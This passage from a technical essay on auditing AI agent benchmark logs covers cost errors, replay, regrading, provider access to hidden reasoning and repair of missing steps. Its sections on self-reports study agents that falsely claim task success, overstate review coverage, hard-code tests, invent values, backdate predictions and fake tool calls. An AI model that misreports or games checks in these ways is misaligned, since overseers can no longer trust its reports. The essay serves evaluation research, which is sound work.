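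The error depended on which scaffold and provider a run used, so it distorted the trade-off between cost and accuracy that HAL was built to show. One airline entry for Claude Opus 4.1 listed $149.98 for a run that cost $74.99, and both are believable prices for fifty tasks. HAL had removed duplicate calls when it prepared transcripts for its own log analysis, but not when it computed costs. Liu recommends counting only the outermost call, or counting each response identifier once, and publishing the ratio between the two totals. A ratio of exactly two would make double counting easy to notice.

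Two records can have the same number of entries but different contents, so the most thorough version compares individual entries in both directions. An entry found only in the outside record is an omission from the harness's log, while one found only in the log is an addition or a change. Dai and colleagues fixed their matching rules before collecting 84 runs with GPT-5.5, then copied 66 of the records and altered one entry in each copy. The comparison caught 64 of the 66 alterations and flagged no entry in the 84 originals as added or changed.

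The comparison did worse on an earlier set of 115 records. It found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the originals under the exceptions that the researchers had written in advance. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool result, which the proxy never receives because no further request goes to the model. Widening the exceptions reduced the false alarms to one, but the researchers had read the records by then, so that figure is biased in the comparison's favor. Evaluators should expect the same problem with a new log format, and should use pilot runs to settle the rules and not change them afterward.

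The proxy can also accurately record false information. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the output of a failing test to a pass before it reached either the model or the log, so the two records agreed on the wrong result. The operating-system layer had kept the exit codes, numbers that processes return to show whether they succeeded, and these exposed all 11 false passes. A record of what was sent to the model therefore can't replace a record of what happened in the environment.

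#### Replaying the actions

Replay tests whether the recorded actions account for the recorded score. The evaluator starts a fresh copy of the environment at the same version, carries out the agent's recorded actions in order, runs the grader and compares the result with the stored score. Liu tried this on airline records whose reference solution has at least two actions besides those that end the run. Replaying HAL's action lists as stored gave the recorded reward in 70% of cases, which rose to 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions from the lists. Those actions had distorted the replay because they could, for example, make a booking that the agent never made, turning a recorded failure into a pass.

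The remaining mismatches are also worth examining. A related check replayed the agent's own calls from runs that had reached the grader, and reproduced the reward in 97% of Tool-Calling runs but only 84% of Generalist runs. Nearly all the Generalist's mismatches were runs that had originally passed but failed on replay, which could mean that some of the agent's calls were missing from the logs Liu used.

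A matching score on replay is weaker evidence of a complete log than it seems. An airline log missing every search would usually still replay to the right score. A failed run would also usually still fail with one action missing, so agreement among passing runs is more informative. Replay also requires an environment that the evaluator can reset, which rules out most tests on live websites.

#### Planting known actions

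The most direct way to test the record is to perform known actions and check whether they appear in it. In place of the model, the evaluator runs a short script that takes one action for each route the record is supposed to cover. The script might call a tool, trigger an error, write a file with a distinctive name, start a child process, contact a local server and schedule a job for a few minutes later. The evaluator then looks for each action in every layer that should contain it. The script should also include a very long message, because a tracer may limit how much text it copies. Bao and colleagues' tracer, for example, copies at most about 128 KiB of text at a time and marks anything longer as truncated.

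The checks themselves need testing in the same way. Otherwise, an evaluator can't tell whether a log passed because it was clean or because the check passes everything. Dai and colleagues tested their comparison between records on the 28 aider runs with known false entries, and it found every one. They also compared each of 199 clean records with the outside record of a different run, and the comparison flagged all 199.

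If a planted action appears in the record, the evaluator knows that the record captures that kind of action under those conditions. The record might still miss the same kind of action when twenty sub-agents are working at once, so the pilot should be about as demanding as the real evaluation. The evaluator should also repeat the pilot after any update to the scaffold, the tracer or the environment.

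### Grading old records again

Updates to the grader also cause problems. Benchmark maintainers often fix their grading code and then offer to regrade saved runs, so that old and new scores remain comparable. When Liu regraded τ²-bench's public files, four telecom scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17, and the code raised no error.

These telecom runs had no simulated customer, and the agent used the customer's tools as well as its own. The grading command identifies such runs by the agent's name, but the four files came from a closely related agent with a different name. The command therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to one of them returned a "not found" message. The command printed a warning for each call but still reported a score. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which is strong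 evidence that the name caused the problem.

Scores can also change when nothing is broken. A new version of τ²-bench changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs, 77 results changed, some from fail to pass and some from pass to fail, and two models swapped places. On the banking tasks, τ²-bench announced a correct fix and published scores from before and after it, but one model still rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

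To keep scores comparable, the evaluator has to store the grader version and the task data version with each score. Before trusting a new grader, they can run it on a few old files with known results and list every task where the verdict changes. Liu also wants the grading command to stop with an error if too many replayed calls return a different result from the original. This would have caught the telecom failure, since every call to a missing tool was a mismatch.

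Once scores are public, reporting an error may not get it corrected. Liu reported the cost error, the grader-written actions and the ungraded runs to HAL on September 3, 2026. On October 7, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three on its own archive, and the leaderboard now carries notes about them. In the notes, HAL states that costs are overstated unevenly and that it has not recalculated them. It also tells users to remove the reference actions from the traces and warns that some are in the middle of a trace. The archived files are unchanged. By November 3, τ²-bench's maintainers had not replied about the telecom problem, and a volunteer's fix was still waiting for approval.

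HAL's confirmation makes those three findings hard to dispute. The telecom finding rests on Liu's analysis alone, although the scripts and data are public. Five weeks is a quick response, but someone who downloaded HAL's traces in August may never see a note on a web page. Liu suggests adding a machine-readable file to the dataset that lists the known errors, the affected records and how to correct them.

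### Asking a provider for what it hides

An evaluator's own logs can't recover reasoning or tool calls that stay on the provider's machines. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that the user of the OpenAI models it tested pays for the model's internal reasoning but never receives it, and that the summary that may be returned instead is often empty. Some providers return the reasoning in encrypted form, which *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) sensibly counts as no access, because the user's software can't read it.

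Evaluators with enough standing can get more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. In its investigation of the July attack, METR read about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, partly on OpenAI's premises. A small fraction of the related activity was missing from the data, so some steps went unseen even under this unusually open arrangement. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty excerpts word for word, so readers of the report can check less than METR could.

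Evaluators without that standing can still make specific requests.

| Request | What it helps to settle | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning for each call, or permission to read it on site | Whether the model refused, held back or lacked the skill | Avoid claims that depend on the reasoning |
| Every call to a provider-run tool, with its arguments, results and errors | What the agent searched for and read | Use a tool that the harness runs, and report the result as a different agent's |
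| The exact model version, kept available throughout | Whether all runs tested the same model | Date every run and repeat some early tasks at the end |
| Any instructions or filters that the provider adds | Whether the model or a filter stopped the work | Report unexplained refusals separately |
| The provider's stored copies of the calls | Whether the evaluator's own record is complete | Compare call and token counts with the bill |

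The last request can be practical. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in their GPT-5.5 runs, and every one was identical to their own. These copies are especially useful when someone doubts the evaluator, because the evaluator cannot change them. They may not include hidden reasoning or the inner steps of provider-run tools, so the evaluator has to ask for those separately.

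Existing rules give some support to evaluators who ask for access, but few details. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Under that wording, evaluators have a stronger case if they can name the claim they want to test and the evidence they are missing. For example, an evaluator who wants to report that an agent found its answers through honest research can fairly say that they can't check this without the search queries and pages.

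Providers have real reasons to hesitate, such as protecting trade secrets and limiting demands on staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, including temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. These safeguards probably suit reasoning text well, since evaluators usually need to read it more than they need to keep it.

A summary of the reasoning can't replace the full text. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* leaves summaries unscored because they are compressed at best and may be unfaithful. A summary might state that the model "checked the booking rules" when the full text shows it guessing at one of them. If a summary doesn't mention that the model recognized a benchmark answer, the evaluator can't conclude that it didn't. Summaries also tend to lose the order of events and the exact wording, which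 an evaluator needs to match a thought to the action that followed. Because the provider's software generates the summary, its provenance tag should name the provider, not the agent. A summary is still useful for choosing which runs to investigate, and the number of reasoning tokens on the bill shows how much text is missing.

Raw reasoning can also be incomplete, because it is the model's own account. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues place such access at the highest of their three levels and think it best suits models that are much more capable than their predecessors.

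## Using the agent's own account of what it did

Agents describe their own work in their raw reasoning, and also when they tell the user how the task went, list the steps they took, keep notes and pass on what their sub-agents told them. An evaluator with a gap in the log will be tempted to rely on these self-reports, since they often describe the missing steps. The examples below are invented, but each could come from an airline run.

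| Kind of self-report | Example | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing claim | "Your refund has been processed." | The final database |
| Summary of steps | "I checked all three of your reservations." | The lookups in the tool log |
| Note kept during the run | "Gold member, so three free bags." | The profile that the tool had returned by then |
| Written reasoning | "She is upset, so I'll make an exception." | The next action, though not the motive |
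| Relayed report | "The search agent found no direct flights." | The sub-agent's own calls and results |

### Claims that the task is done

A false success is a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for them in 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by eight models, of which 1,730 had failed the benchmark's check. A program sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's closing message. The agent announced a completed action in 616 of them (36%) and admitted failure, asked to proceed or handed the customer over in 753 (44%). The other 361 were ambiguous. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them.

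False success made up 45% of the failures on airline tasks and slightly more on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer also has tools and can check whether the phone works, which may well discourage an agent from announcing a repair too early. Advani doesn't claim to have shown this, because only one part of the benchmark works this way and it produced only 15 cases.

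Some of the 616 claims may also be true. An agent can cancel a flight, tell the customer so, and then fail the task because it charged for the wrong number of bags on another booking. The task itself can be faulty too. In their audit, Kirgis and colleagues found that half of the original airline tasks were.

AppWorld, whose tasks involve simulated personal apps, gives a cleaner measure because its agents write "success" or "fail" into a database when they finish. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent wrote either word, it wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). Advani excluded two of the four agent designs, which write "success" whenever they finish, and 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing anything. The figure is also a poor guide to current agents because the models tested, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old.

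Newer agents have the same problem, at least with robots. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) control robot arms in tasks such as setting a table. The agents had to decide when they were finished, and a separate program scored the result without showing them the score. On the 30 simulated tasks, Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming it had completed the task, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its failed episodes.

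The agents often had evidence that they had failed. On 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues gave a fresh model only the last camera images the agent received before a false claim. The model recognized the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's cases and 80.9% of Codex's. Claude Code had made 69.7% of its claims without looking again, and Codex 92.1%. The fresh-model check is easy to copy, but an evaluator should also run it on successful episodes, since a judge that calls everything a failure would catch every false claim.

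Asking a language model to judge the transcript is a weaker safeguard, because confident wording also misleads the judge. In Advani's tests, three judge models on average rated runs that ended with a confident message as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. The best judge did somewhat better when Advani removed the closing message.

### Summaries, notes and relayed reports

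An agent can also misreport its work, whether or not the result is right. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them how they had scoped the review. All the files fit within each model's context window. The researchers ran each task 20 times per model, for a total of 1,140 runs because one model refused three of the tasks.

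Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent or a sub-agent had received even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, 774 runs (67.9%) were incomplete. They had also planted defects in the files, so they could see what harm the gaps did.

| Coverage and what the agent said about it | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
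| Incomplete, claimed a complete review | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Incomplete, did not mention the gap | 213 | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 152 | 367 of 478 (77%) |

False claims of a complete review outnumbered actual complete reviews, so most such claims were false even if every complete run made one. But the agent's admissions of gaps were useful, because the runs containing them missed the largest share of the defects, and a reader of those reports would have known to look again.

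These rates come from demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks partly to bring out the behavior, because simpler tasks did not do so reliably. A language model assigned the last three labels in the table. For ordinary use, the researchers cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes it found, which is not the percentage of sessions with a misreport.

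In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models 1,200 times, requiring sub-agents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest. Requiring sub-agents led to more complete reviews. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with a false claim or an undisclosed gap rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. Delegation also changed which reviews remained incomplete, so the incomplete reviews with and without sub-agents are not quite comparable. Still, the experiment gives no reason to rely on a lead agent to check its sub-agents' coverage, and Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

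An evaluator can easily mistake a sub-agent's report for stronger evidence than it is. If a sub-agent reports that all tests pass, its message reaches the lead agent as a tool result, just as output from the environment does. If the provenance tag doesn't name the sub-agent, the evaluator may think the message confirms the lead agent's claim, when the lead agent is only repeating the message.

Notes written during a run have the advantage that the agent didn't yet know the final result, but they can still be wrong. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, compared research agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged results, using 310 experiments on speeding up the training of a small language model and 150 on chip design. Of the experiments the agents called improvements, only 16% on the training task and 29% on chip design had beaten the run's best result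 so far. On chip design, the experiments the agents said nothing about beat it about as often (31%).

Verdicts of "no improvement" on the training task were much more reliable, since only 1% of those experiments had beaten the best result. The false claims of improvement were not necessarily dishonest. Rerunning one configuration changed the result by more than most of the tested changes did, so an agent could easily mistake luck for progress. Some agents may also have meant "better than my last attempt".

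Agents act on these notes. In the training task, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real. An evaluator therefore can't confirm a note by showing that the agent's later steps fit it, because the agent would have taken the same steps if the note were false.

### What a claim of success is worth

Suppose that an agent claims success at the end of 98% of its successful runs and 75% of its failed runs. An evaluator has lost a run's final state and, before reading the closing message, considers success and failure equally likely. In 1,000 such runs, the numbers would be as follows.

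| | Claim of success | No claim of success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Failed | 375 | 125 | 500 |
| Share that succeeded | 490 of 865 (57%) | 10 of 135 (7%) | 50% |

The claim raises the chance of success from 50% to only about 57%, while the lack of a claim lowers it to about 7%. In general, if p is the chance of success beforehand, a is the share of successful runs that claim success, and b is the share of failed runs that do, then

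P(success | claim) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

P(success | no claim) = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)).

The agent claims success in a fraction a of successful runs and a fraction b of failed runs. A claim therefore multiplies the odds of success by a/b, which here is about 1.3, and no claim multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b), or 0.08. A claim is weak evidence because the agent claims success nearly as often when it fails as when it succeeds. For a claim to raise the chance of success from 50% to 90%, the agent could make one in no more than about 11% of failed runs.

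The robot episodes are close to this example. The rates that Bai and colleagues report imply that the agents claimed success in almost every episode that succeeded. When Claude Code claimed success, it had therefore succeeded about 74% of the time, compared with about 70% across all its episodes. For Codex, the figures were about 78% and 72%. An episode that ended without a claim of success had almost certainly failed.

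That last inference doesn't hold for every agent. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, where the agent sees only camera images and has to end each task with a report. They scored whether the agent reached the goal separately from whether it also reported the state correctly. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 tasks, but in 201 of those it carried on, mostly moving around the house, until it ran out of steps. It ran out of steps without reporting in 661 tasks in total, so it had reached the goal in 30% of the tasks with no report, compared with 40% of all tasks.

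Another model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, reached the goal about as often (404 tasks) but reported correctly in 371 of those tasks, compared with 174 for InternVL. A benchmark that required a correct report and published only one score would make InternVL look far worse at household tasks than it is. Chen and colleagues found the opposite fault in Claude Sonnet 4, whose reports contradicted the state of the house in 69.9% of tasks. Across the ten models they analyzed most closely, 65% to 88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress.

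An evaluator therefore has to estimate a and b for each agent and environment, using pilot runs whose outcomes are known. In Advani's τ²-bench data, the share of failed runs that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Two models with those false-claim rates could each succeed half the time and claim 98% of their successes. An evaluator who accepted their claims wherever the outcome was missing would then credit the first with success in about 56% of those runs and the second in about 89%.

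Several reports from the same agent provide little more evidence than one. An agent that wrongly believes it issued a refund will probably mention the refund in its notes, summary and closing message, so multiplying the odds by 1.3 for each would count the same mistake three times.

### Using a report without trusting it

A self-report is most useful for finding other evidence. If an agent says it refunded $686, the evaluator can search the tool log and the database for a refund of that amount. The wording can also help the evaluator choose which runs to inspect. Advani trained a simple classifier on the text of τ²-bench runs. The 10% of runs it selected for review included 72% of the false successes, though half of the selected runs were false alarms. The classifier did much worse on a type of task it had not seen, so an evaluator would need to label some examples from their own tasks before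 using it.

An agent's admission of failure may count against it, since few successful runs contain one. Direct evidence should still override the admission. If the final database is correct, the agent reached the result, even if it said it had failed. The evaluator also has to distinguish admissions of failure from legitimate ways to end a run. Advani's program grouped transfers to a human with admissions of failure, but in some customer-service tasks a transfer is the right thing to do.

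Admissions of failure will stay informative only while agents have no reason to avoid them. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward a convincing summary over an honest report of partial work, and they note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. If an admission lowers a score and a false claim doesn't, developers who train on that score will teach their agents to stop admitting failure. An evaluator should give a failed task zero whether the agent admits the failure or claims success, and count the two cases separately.

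An agent's report should earn credit only when something the agent doesn't control confirms it. A closing claim by itself doesn't change the bounds on a score, because an agent can make the claim after a success or a failure. The lowest possible score is still 0 and the highest is still 1. The 57% in the example is a probability, so recording the run as a pass would ignore the 43% chance that it failed.

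It isn't always obvious what an agent controls. AppWorld's "success" entry is in the environment's database, but the agent wrote it, and a grader that relied on it would have passed all 1,425 false successes. Similarly, a passing test is weak evidence if the agent wrote or edited the test. Shi and colleagues apply a similar rule to research agents, under which a statement can propose a claim but only the result of an executed action can support or refute it. When scoring, the evaluator should also ask who designed the action, because an agent can run a real experiment that was never going to contradict its claim.

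The confirmation also has to test what the agent claims. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks that told the agent whether each grasp or placement had worked. Passing these checks doesn't show that the task succeeded, since a robot can place every domino without dropping one and still space them too far apart to knock each other over. With the checks, the agent claimed completion in 13 of 16 failed episodes (81.2%), compared with 14 of 16 (87.5%) without them.

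### Written reasoning and claims of foresight

An agent's written reasoning is testimony, just as its closing message is, though it can seem more candid because the agent does not appear to be addressing anyone. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success in Advani's data, wrote an average of 1,274 characters of reasoning before its false claims, against 486 for the other models. It gave reasons why the action should have worked but did not check whether it had. This is only one model, but it is a good reason not to treat long or careful reasoning as a sign of verification.

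An evaluator can check a claim such as "I have now read the baggage policy" against the log. A stated motive is harder to check, since models can leave out the real reason for an answer. An agent's reasoning is most persuasive when it counts against the agent and the agent's actions confirm it. If a coding agent writes that the tests cover only ten cases and that it will hard-code those, then does so in its next edit, the evaluator needs little more evidence of what happened. If the reasoning contains no such plan, the agent may still have hard-coded the answers.

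In research tasks, a result is more convincing if the agent predicted it, but an agent may get a surprising result and then write that it had expected it. Shi and colleagues call this timeline forgery. They guard against it with an append-only record, where the harness can add entries but nobody can change old ones.

A language model first extracts each prediction from the record along with an exact quotation. A program then looks for the quotation in the step it supposedly came from and discards the prediction if the quotation isn't there. This lets the evaluator compare the step where the prediction first appears with the step that returned the result. If the result arrived at step 40 and the prediction first appears at step 60, the agent gets no credit for foresight.

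The agent's own notes file can't serve this purpose, because the agent could later add a prediction under an earlier date. The harness's record would contain the edit. Smyth and colleagues note that agents have also faked tool calls, which is another reason for provenance tags. An agent also can't do well just by writing down many predictions, because Shi and colleagues give credit only for those that an executed action later tested.

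The method depends on the record including the agent's reasoning. If the provider hides that reasoning, the agent may have made a prediction that the evaluator can't see. The evaluator can then refuse credit for foresight but can't conclude that the agent forged anything. Missing reasoning can also distort scores. On a measure of whether experiments answered questions that the agent had written down, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.08 and 0.29, while the other four models scored between 0.42 and 0.51. Shi and colleagues warn that a model whose record omits its reasoning will score low on this measure, so the scores may reflect what the records include more than how well the models do research.

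### Accounts by the people who use agents

People are often the only source for what no log contains, such as how long a task would have taken without AI, but their accounts need checking too. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. METR's follow-up (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had sped them up, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates a more robust lesson from the trial than the slowdown.

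The follow-up began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because some developers would not take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

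Self-reports are far more positive. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven respondents reported ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

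## Reconstructing steps that were not recorded

An account of a missing step, whether from the agent or a person, still needs confirmation. When no direct record exists, an evaluator can try to infer the step from other evidence, such as a change in the database or a later action that depends on it. Every such inference rests on assumptions. It is strongest when they concern only how the environment works, and weakest when they include the agent behaving as agents usually do or as its instructions required.

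### Working from the environment

The best-supported method is to compare the environment before and after the run. In τ-bench, tool calls are the only way to change the database, so a new reservation shows that a booking call succeeded even if the call is missing from the log. The reservation also shows most of the call's contents, such as the flights and the passenger. These inferences assume that nobody else changed the data and that the two snapshots cover everything relevant. Snapshots also don't record the order of changes, so a reservation with three bags could come from one call, or from a booking with two bags and a later change.

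An evaluator can also infer an earlier step from a later one that would be impossible without it. *Repairing Event Logs Using Stochastic Process Models* (Rogge-Solti, Mans and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a hospital log that records a patient leaving the operating room but not entering it, though the patient must have entered. *Improving Documentation by Repairing Event Logs* (2013), by the same researchers, mentions an assessment that always precedes treatment but that staff sometimes forget to document. Inferring the assessment from the treatment relies on the hospital's habits, because the treatment could still go ahead if a nurse skipped the assessment.

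Yao and colleagues built some of the airline's restrictions into the tools, so a booking call returns an error if the payment method isn't in the customer's profile. Other restrictions, such as the baggage allowance, exist only in the written policy. A successful booking therefore proves that the payment method was in the profile, but not that the agent checked the customer's membership tier before entering the number of bags.

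The most common mistake evaluators make when reconstructing missing steps is to infer them from a correct answer. On CORE-Bench, where agents should run a paper's code, Kapoor and colleagues found that o4-mini guessed results from prior knowledge in one run and, in another, searched the code for an axis label it should have read from the output. When a script kept failing, DeepSeek V3 edited it to include invented values. If the log is lost and the final report contains the right number, the agent may have run the code, found the number in the paper, or copied it from the benchmark's answers. The final state is the same in all three cases, so the evaluator can't tell them apart without a trace of the computation, such as the operating system's record of the processes that ran.

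Replay can also fill gaps in a record. The evaluator repeats the recorded actions from a saved state and collects whatever the log lacks, such as the results of a flight search. In τ-bench, a repeated search returns what the agent saw, provided that the log has every earlier change in the right order and doesn't include the grader's actions, which Liu found in HAL's records. Replay restores only the environment's side of the run, not the customer's replies or the agent's decisions, which language models produced.

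### Aligning a log with a procedure

If the environment doesn't show whether a step happened, an evaluator may turn to the procedure that the agent was supposed to follow. Process mining, the study of business processes through their logs, has a well-developed method for this called conformance checking. In *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, Rozinat and van der Aalst use the invented example of an insurer that is supposed to consult an expert on every high-value claim. In one of their logs, 51 of the 252 high-value claims have no recorded consultation. Conformance checking finds those 51 claims but can't show whether each consultation was skipped or just not logged.

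*Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) and *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) both still describe alignment as the state-of-the-art technique. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, 2012) explains that an alignment compares the log with one complete path through the procedure. When an event matches a step, the alignment moves forward in both the log and the path without a penalty. An event with no matching step adds a penalty of 1, as does a step with no matching event. The program searches the allowed paths for the alignment with the lowest total penalty, which several alignments may share.

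Take an airline procedure with five steps: read the booking, check the policy, obtain the customer's consent, write the change and confirm it to the customer. The log contains only three of them. The cheapest alignment is this:

| Log | Procedure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read | 0 |
| – | Check policy | 1 |
| – | Obtain consent | 1 |
| Write | Write | 0 |
| Confirm | Confirm | 0 |

The total cost is 2. To turn this into a score between 0 and 1, called fitness, van der Aalst and colleagues divide by the cost of matching nothing at all, which here is three unmatched events plus five unmatched steps:

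fitness = 1 − 2 / (3 + 5) = 0.75.

A log that lacks the read and the confirmation also has a fitness of 0.75, even though it contains the customer's consent, so the score should not be read as three-quarters of a pass. An evaluator can penalize a missing consent more heavily than a missing confirmation, but this adds no evidence about what happened in the gap.

Alignment has shown where the record departs from the procedure, but not whether the two inserted steps took place. The answer differs for each. In HAL's Tool-Calling scaffold, the policy is part of the system prompt, so an agent can check it without producing any event, and the missing entry isn't evidence either way. Rozinat and van der Aalst allow for such tasks, and give a telephone call as an example. In the Generalist scaffold, the agent has to open a file to read the policy. If the tool log is complete and has no such call,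 the agent almost certainly never read it.

Consent should appear as a message from the customer. The database proves that the write happened, but it has no field for consent, and the tool works without consent.

An evaluator who controls the environment could close this gap by making the tool require a code that only the customer can supply. A successful write would then prove that the customer had given the code. But the agent could no longer make the change without the code, so the test would stop measuring whether the agent asks when it doesn't have to.

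### When the repair assumes the answer

Conformance checking usually takes the log as true and treats a missing step as a departure from the procedure. Rogge-Solti and colleagues instead assume that hospital staff followed the procedure and that a missing entry is a documentation error. Their program finds the alignments that best match the log to the procedure, then picks the most probable one based on how often past cases took each branch and how often staff forget an entry. It then inserts the missing events and estimates when they happened. In one worked example, using the times of later events reduces the standard deviation of a missing step's duration from 3 to 1.83, which narrows down when the step happened, assuming it did.

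The researchers tested the method on surgery records from a Dutch clinic, where only 570 of 1,310 cases fitted the procedure perfectly. They deleted events at random from those 570 and measured how many the method restored. It did well on the twelve steps that the procedure requires for every patient, but it could not restore a lone optional step, such as giving preventive antibiotics.

This is a fair test of whether the program can restore deleted entries, but staff had recorded every missing step before the researchers deleted its entry. The test therefore can't show how the program would handle a step that staff skipped. Whether the program fills a blank depends on whether the procedure requires the step. It restores a missing incision entry but not a missing antibiotic entry, although both leave the same blank in the log, because the procedure requires an incision.

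Rogge-Solti and colleagues state this assumption openly and advise using the method with care, on standardized processes with few deviations. The assumption is far less safe for an agent under test. They note that when steps have a fixed order, one surviving event is enough to restore the whole sequence. If the airline log contained only the write, the repaired version would show an agent that read the booking, checked the policy, obtained consent and confirmed the change.

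A short calculation shows where the error enters. Let s be the chance that the agent obtains consent before a write, and m the chance that the harness loses the exchange when it happens. If the log contains no consent, then

P(consent | none recorded) = sm / (sm + 1 − s).

Suppose the agent obtains consent in 90% of its runs, but the log of one run shows no consent. If the harness loses only 2% of such exchanges, the chance that consent took place is about 15%, because the log would probably have recorded it. If the harness loses half of them, the chance is about 82%. If the whole conversation is gone, m is 1 and the chance is 90%, the evaluator's starting figure. Repair sets s to 1 because the procedure has no path without consent, so the formula gives certainty whatever the quality of the log.

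A reconstruction that assumes competent or permitted behavior can't serve as evidence of that behavior, and one that assumes misconduct can't serve as evidence of misconduct. Such assumptions can also remove evidence that the log does contain. Suppose the procedure requires the customer's agreement before the write, but the log shows the agreement after it. Repairing the log to fit the procedure would put the agreement first, and a run that probably broke the rule would appear to have followed it.

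Even when the agent followed the procedure, more than one repair may be possible. If n steps could come in any order and take similar times, the chance of guessing the order correctly is 1/n!, or 1 in 120 for five steps. A procedure with a loop allows infinitely many repairs. Recorded data can sometimes narrow the choice. In an example from *Enhancing workflow-nets with data for trace completion* (2017), the order of a bank's steps fits either a student loan or a worker loan, but the amount, over 30,000, fits only the worker loan.

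Alignment is still useful for finding where steps may be missing. Rogge-Solti and colleagues intended their repaired logs partly to prompt staff to check whether they had forgotten to document something. An evaluator can likewise ask the provider for the messages between the read and the write, since asking the agent would only produce another self-report.

### Asking a model to fill the gap

The weakest method needs no procedure. *Graph-based Event Log Repair* (2025) describes one program that completes a broken record from the most similar complete ones, and another that predicts the missing labels with a neural network. A language model asked what probably happened between two log lines does much the same, with its training as an extra source. All of these assume that the missing stretch resembles other runs, and they need enough of those runs to be complete. According to *A Deep Learning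 Approach for Repairing Missing Activity Labels in Event Logs* (2022), two earlier methods don't work when most records have gaps.

The larger problem for an evaluator is that the steps most worth finding are often unusual, and a method that predicts the usual step will replace them with ordinary ones. Steps also tend to go missing for a reason. SWE-agent dropped replies because they contained several tool calls or an invalid one, so a model trained on its surviving records would have learned only from calls that the program accepted, and would fill the gaps with similar calls. Statisticians call such data "not missing at random", because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Rogge-Solti and colleagues exclude this case from their method. An evaluator can hide steps from complete logs and measure how well a model restores them, but a good result on steps hidden at random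 doesn't show that the model can restore steps lost for a reason.

A model is more useful for suggesting two accounts of the missing steps, one in which the run passes and one in which it fails. The evaluator can then check both against the evidence.

### Grading and marking reconstructed steps

These methods give conclusions of very different strength, so each step should carry a grade.

| Grade | Test | Example from the airline |
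|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Something other than the agent logged the step directly | The harness logged the write |
| Necessarily implied | Every trajectory compatible with the evidence contains the step | The log lost the booking call, but the database gained a reservation |
| Probable | The step is likely, but a compatible trajectory lacks it | The conversation is lost, and this agent obtained consent in nine of ten comparable runs |
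| Unknown | The evidence gives no sound basis for an estimate | The conversation is lost, and nobody knows how often this agent asks |

When an agent states in a recorded message that the customer agreed, the agreement itself is at most probable until something else confirms it. If the conversation log is known to be complete and contains no agreement, the evaluator has no missing step to reconstruct and should record a violation.

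How much a grade is worth depends on the claim.

| Claim | What can earn credit |
|---|---|
| The agent reached the result | Recorded or necessarily implied steps |
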